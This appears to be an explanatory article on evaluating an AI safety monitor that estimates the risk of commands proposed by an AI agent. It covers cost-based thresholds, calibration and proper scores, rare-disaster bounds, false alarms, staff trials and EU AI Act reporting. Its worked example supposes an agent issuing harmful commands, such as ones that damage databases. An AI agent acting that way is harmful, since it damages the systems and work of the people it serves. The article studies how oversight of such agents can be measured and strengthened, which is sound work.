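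## How to test an AI adviser against the stakes

The lender could measure its own expense to tell that the broker's calibrated reports were worthless, and an overseer can test an AI adviser the same way. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes commands, and a separate monitor assigns each one a probability of causing harm. The company wants to know whether its overseer should rely on those probabilities.

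### From costs to thresholds

The company starts by listing what the overseer can do with a command: let it run, hold it for a check, or block it. It then estimates the time lost in each case, counting one check, which takes an engineer 15 minutes, as one unit. Blocking a harmless command wastes an hour of work, or 4 units. Repairing the damage from a harmful one takes 2.5 to 12.5 hours, or 10 to 50 units.

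Checking is better than letting a command run when the risk is above 1 divided by the loss from harm, which puts the threshold between 2% and 10%. Blocking is better than checking only when 4(1 − q) is less than 1, that is, when the risk q is above 75%. The monitor's risk estimates in this example never exceed 40%, so the company can leave blocking out of the test.

Rough estimates are enough to start with. A company that doesn't know whether to score the harm from a harmful command at 10 or 50 still knows that plain accuracy, which assumes a threshold of 50%, is the wrong measure.

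### Expense across the range

The company needs commands whose outcomes it can learn regardless of what the overseer decided. Otherwise, any harm that the overseer's checks prevented would be missing from the records. So the company runs 2,000 past commands in a copy of its systems, and 80 of them do harm.

| Stated risk | Commands | Harmful | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% |
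| 3% | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| 12% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 40% | 100 | 24 | 24% |

The expected calibration error is 0.02, which most evaluators would consider good. The next step is to calculate how much the overseer would have spent by treating the stated risks as accurate.

Suppose each unchecked harmful command causes a loss of 30 and each check a loss of 1. The overseer should then check any command with more than a 3.3% chance of being harmful. Checking the 300 commands rated 12% or 40% adds 300 to the loss, and the 36 harmful commands among the other 1,700 add 1,080, for a total of 1,380. Without advice, the overseer would do best to check everything, for a loss of 2,000. With perfect foresight, the overseer would check only the 80 harmful commands, for a loss of 80. In hindsight, the best cutoff would have been low enough to include the "3%" commands, which would have reduced the total loss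 to 980.

The company repeats this for other losses. The last two columns give the relative economic value, which is the share of the possible saving that the overseer gets.

| Loss from harm | Threshold | No advice | Face value | Best cutoff | Perfect foresight | Value at face value | Value with best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 800 | 660 | 660 | 80 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 5% | 1,600 | 1,020 | 920 | 80 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
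| 30 | 3.3% | 2,000 | 1,380 | 980 | 80 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 2% | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 80 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The monitor is worth having at all four losses. Understating the "3%" risks does no harm at either end of the range, where 3% and 6% lead to the same decision. It does substantial harm in the middle, and at a loss of 30 the overseer gives up 400 of the 1,020 units the monitor could have saved.

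Some of that may be luck. The saving of 400 from checking the "3%" commands has a standard error of about 160, so it is probably real. At a loss of 20, the saving is 100 and the standard error is 106, so the company would need more records to know whether checking them is worthwhile. It should also choose the cutoff on one part of the records and measure the expense on another.

### When the costs are uncertain

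If harms vary in size and nobody can tell in advance which commands would do the most damage, the overseer should average the losses first and then calculate one threshold. Suppose nine harms in ten cause a loss of 10 and the tenth causes a loss of 300. The average loss is 39, so the threshold is 2.6%. Averaging the separate thresholds for the two sizes would give 9%, which is far too high because it almost ignores the large harms.

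If the company is instead unsure which average is right, or which of several departments will use the monitor, it should test a range of thresholds. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found that machine learning researchers seldom do anything like this. The team used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML and FAccT, more than half of the papers on yes/no classifiers reported accuracy. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

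The researchers recommend judging a classifier by its users' regret compared with perfect foresight. The Brier score averages this regret over all thresholds, but their score averages it only over a plausible range, from a to b. Their score lies between one for a single known overseer and calibration decision loss, which allows for every possible user.

The calculation is simple. Move every stated probability below a up to a, and every one above b down to b. Call the result p\*, and do the same to the outcomes y, so that y\* is a for a harmless command and b for a harmful one. Then

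average regret = [average of (y − p\*)² − average of (y − y\*)²] / 2(b − a).

The paper's formula omits the factor of 2. Including it doubles the scores but doesn't affect how they rank classifiers. Clipping the probabilities works because differences outside the range can't change a decision. If the monitor assigned 80% instead of 40% to its riskiest commands, its Brier score would worsen from 0.037 to 0.051, which is worse than always assigning the base rate. Its average regret between 2% and 10% would stay the same, since overseers with thresholds in that range would check those commands either way.

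Flores and colleagues tried their score on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women whose risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which the researchers had adjusted for a threshold of 2%, had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Scored only over the clinical range, it did best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662.

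Comparing the models with a no-advice baseline would have strengthened this result. The paper appears to report scores without dividing them by the width of the range. On that scale, giving tamoxifen to every woman would score at most 0.000624, so the three ordinary models were worse for these decisions than using no model.

The monitor's average regret between thresholds of 2% and 10% is 0.0235 of the loss from a harmful command, 33% lower than the base rate's 0.0351. But this score, from Flores and colleagues, assumes a constant loss from harm, as they acknowledge, and varies the cost of a check, whereas the company knows what a check costs and is unsure about the loss. If the company averages its expense over losses spread evenly from 10 to 50, the monitor achieves 42% of the possible saving. The company should average its own expense directly and also keep the figures for separate thresholds,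 because neither average shows the problem around 3%.

### The same test with people

So far the overseer has been a rule that follows the stated probabilities exactly. Real overseers misread probabilities, and they also know things that the monitor doesn't. The company therefore assigns staff at random to two teams and tells both that a harmful command costs 20. Each team reviews all 2,000 commands, but only one sees the monitor's probabilities. Suppose these are the results:

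| | Commands checked | Harmful commands missed | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the monitor | 400 | 50 | 1,400 |
| Staff with the monitor | 375 | 34 | 1,055 |
| Program that checks above 5% | 300 | 36 | 1,020 |
| Program that checks at 3% or more | 800 | 6 | 920 |

Without the monitor, the staff spent less than the 1,600 that an overseer would spend by relying on the base rate. So the monitor saves them 345, not the 580 that the earlier comparison suggested. An evaluator who leaves out the unaided team will usually overstate how much a monitor helps experienced staff.

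The simpler program did slightly better than the staff who had the monitor, but the company should look at which harms each caught before choosing. Suppose the staff checked 40 of the "1%" commands and found three of the six harmful ones. Adding these 40 checks to the second program's usual ones would reduce the expense from 920 to 900. Three harms are too few to rely on, but they are a reason to let staff add checks while a larger trial continues.

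The test should contain about the same share of harmful commands as the real work. Making half of them harmful would save time, but staff would probably then check more readily than they do at work, where they find harm in one command out of 25.

### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are much worse than a day of repairs. If losing a production database would be 1,000 times as bad as having to do a check, the threshold for checking is a 0.1% chance of that loss, and the company may never have lost one.

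A record without harm still sets an upper limit on the risk. If the risk per command is p, the chance that n commands all turn out harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For n above 30, 3/n therefore approximates the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. If one harm does occur, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

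| Threshold | Cases needed with no harm | Cases needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

None of the 1,200 commands that the monitor rated "1%" destroyed a database, so the upper limit on that risk is 0.25%. This is too high for the overseer to stop checking them. The true risk may be far lower, but if it were 0.25%, each unchecked command would have an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 1 for a check. The company can learn more without running commands unchecked, because a check that would reveal the danger adds a clean case when it finds none. The overseer can therefore check the next 1,800 commands and then reconsider.

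The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. An overseer learns little about other commands from three thousand near-copies of one command, and a new version of the agent may behave differently enough to make the old record irrelevant.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits also exaggerates the risk. Suppose ten kinds of command are equally common, and each has a clean record of 300 cases. The limit for each kind is 1%, so the average of the ten limits is also 1%. But the combined record of 3,000 clean cases puts the limit on the overall risk at 0.1%. The company can use the pooled limit for the average command, but that limit doesn't establish that every kind is that safe.

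Average expense is also a poor guide when one loss could ruin the company. As events become rarer, the total loss varies more relative to its average. Stephenson shows that, for an overseer who receives no warnings, the ratio of the loss's standard deviation to its average approaches 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of events. If a company expects one disaster in 25 years, the standard deviation of its annual loss is about five times the average.

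Such a company should also set a limit on the chance of any disaster in a year. If the overseer approves 10,000 commands a year and each carries a risk of 0.01%, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. To keep it below 1%, the average risk must be below one in a million. Confirming this from clean cases alone would take three million of them, so the company would do better to limit the possible damage, for example with backups and restricted permissions.

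Stephenson also concludes that, for vanishingly rare events, warnings can lower the average loss only if they are much rarer than the events. This conclusion depends on the hit rate falling towards zero for extreme events while the cost-loss ratio does not, so it needn't apply to an overseer whose losses are enormous. Under his formula, there can be up to H/(C/L) warnings for each event, where H is the hit rate and C/L is the cost-loss ratio. With a hit rate of 50% and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1%, that is 500 warnings per disaster.

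### Judging a monitor by its disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has occurred, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. The paper recounts how a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

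An alarmist adviser that gave every command a 90% chance of being harmful would have a Brier score of 0.01 on the 80 harmful commands, much better than the monitor's 0.73. Over all 2,000 commands, however, the alarmist would score 0.78, and the monitor would beat it with 0.037.

Giving the harmful cases extra weight creates the same incentive. Suppose an evaluator counts each harmful command 20 times because harm is 20 times as costly as a check. A monitor that believes the risk is 4% would then get its best expected Brier score by stating

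(20 × 0.04) / (20 × 0.04 + 0.96) = 45%.

An overseer with a 5% threshold would then count the stakes twice, so every case should have the same weight in the score.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated forecasts of a quantity that varies around zero. One forecaster knew everything predictable about each case, and a second knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", had the same information as the first but always added 2.5 to the forecast. The table gives the forecasters' continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), where lower is better. Extreme cases are those with the highest 5% of outcomes.

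| Forecaster | All cases | Extreme cases only | Threshold-weighted, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The threshold-weighted score in the last column emphasises extremes without rewarding a forecaster who predicts them too often. The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier scores for many yes/no questions, each about whether the outcome will be above a certain level. The threshold-weighted version keeps only the questions about extreme levels but scores them in every case, so false alarms on quiet days count against the forecaster. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) used this score for the same reason when comparing an AI weather model with the European Centre's ensemble.

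These weights apply to the severity of the outcome, not to the overseer's decision threshold. The company could use them if its monitor forecast a probability distribution for the hours of repair a command would cause. If the monitor gives only the probability of harm, an ordinary proper score over all cases is enough to avoid the dilemma. If it gave a single number for the damage, the company would need different scores. Lerch and colleagues knew of no obvious solution for such forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provided one.

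Threshold-weighted scores can't compensate for having few disasters in the data. In the table, they barely distinguish the first two forecasters. Lerch and colleagues simulated comparisons between two forecasts, one of which was exactly right, and found that the ordinary logarithmic score often identified the correct one more reliably than weighted scores did.

An investigation after an incident should therefore start from the stated risk. If a command rated 3% destroys something, investigators should collect all the commands rated 3% and count how many caused harm. In the company's records, 30 of the 500 commands rated 3% caused harm, when a 3% risk would mean about 15. That excess is good evidence of a fault, while the single incident would not have been.

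### False alarms, repeated losses and limited time

An overseer who checks commands that each carry a 5% risk will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, on average. Even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated, 20 such checks will all find nothing 36% of the time. The cost-loss model counts only the time these checks take, but repeatedly finding nothing may also make the overseer less willing to carry out the next check.

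In an experiment by Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), reported in *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who received probability forecasts revised their beliefs about the forecasts' accuracy after false alarms. Stating a probability instead of a plain warning therefore doesn't fully protect an adviser's reputation.

In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith worked out how a forecaster should respond if false alarms make people ignore warnings. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when precautions cost almost nothing. This is close to the 60% used by the UK's severe weather warning service. However, their equation implies that forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the probabilities for rare harms are distributed very differently.

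The result is worse for the company under a similar assumption, in which harm costs 20 and the share of recommended checks that staff carry out equals the share of warnings that prove correct.

| The monitor warns about | Expense if staff always comply | Expense if compliance matches accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "40%" commands only | 1,220 | 1,509 |
| "12%" and above | 1,020 | 1,515 |
| "3%" and above | 920 | 1,537 |

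Warning only about the riskiest commands is now best, but the choice hardly matters, because every option costs almost as much as the 1,600 for having no monitor. The assumption is extreme, but the result suggests that the company should work on compliance before raising the threshold. It could have a program hold the commands automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to believe each warning.

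In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, a World Bank working paper, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) included both lost trust and compounding losses in relative economic value. One penalty grows with the number of consecutive misses and another with the number of consecutive false alarms, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility Guide* (2026) for the study. The researchers tested linear growth and two strengths of geometric growth for the penalties.

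They applied the measure to five-day forecasts for cities in South Asia and southern Europe, comparing the European Centre's physics-based model with its AI model. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model caught more of the extremes and was better when protection was cheap, while the AI model gave fewer false alarms and was better when protection was expensive. The choice of penalties often changed the conclusions substantially. These penalties are assumptions, and a company would have to estimate from its own records how much trust a run of false alarms destroys.

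The two penalties have opposite effects on the best threshold. Suppose harmful commands always come in threes, as when an agent copies a faulty setting to three systems, and each command costs twice as much as the one before. If the first costs 20, the three cost 140, an average of about 47 each. The best threshold for checking then falls from 5% to about 2%. A penalty for false alarms would push it back up. To measure either effect, the company has to keep its records in chronological order, because the table of totals doesn't show runs.

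The overseer may also have time for only 300 checks. They should then check the commands with the highest stated risks, which catches 44 of the 80 harms. Flores and colleagues recommend measures of ranking for such fixed budgets, because only the order of the probabilities matters when the overseer will use every check. But an overseer who used a budget of 1,000 checks would check 200 of the "1%" commands. If a harm counts as a loss of 20 and a check as a loss of 1, each of those 200 checks prevents an expected loss of only 0.1. The overseer should therefore treat a budget as a maximum, and still needs accurate probabilities to know when to stop.

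The company can also use these records to decide whether to pay for more time. Going from 300 checks to 800 would prevent 30 harms. The net saving would be 100 if a harmful command costs 20, and 1,000 if it costs 50.

### What providers must report

The company could run this test only because it had the outcomes. An overseer who buys a monitor may have to rely on what the provider reports. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which won't include every monitor. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the instructions for use to give the accuracy the provider tested and users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where applicable, give information that helps users interpret the output. When appropriate, they must report performance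 for particular groups of people.

These duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, notes that delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

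The aai-institute page *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act defines "accuracy" loosely. The provider of the monitor in this example could report an accuracy of 96%. The monitor never states a risk above 50%, so it counts as predicting "no harm" every time and is wrong only for the 80 harmful commands. A monitor that always stated 0% would have the same accuracy. An overseer should instead ask for the stated risks, with the number of commands and harms at each level. With those four rows, any overseer can calculate the expense at their own threshold.
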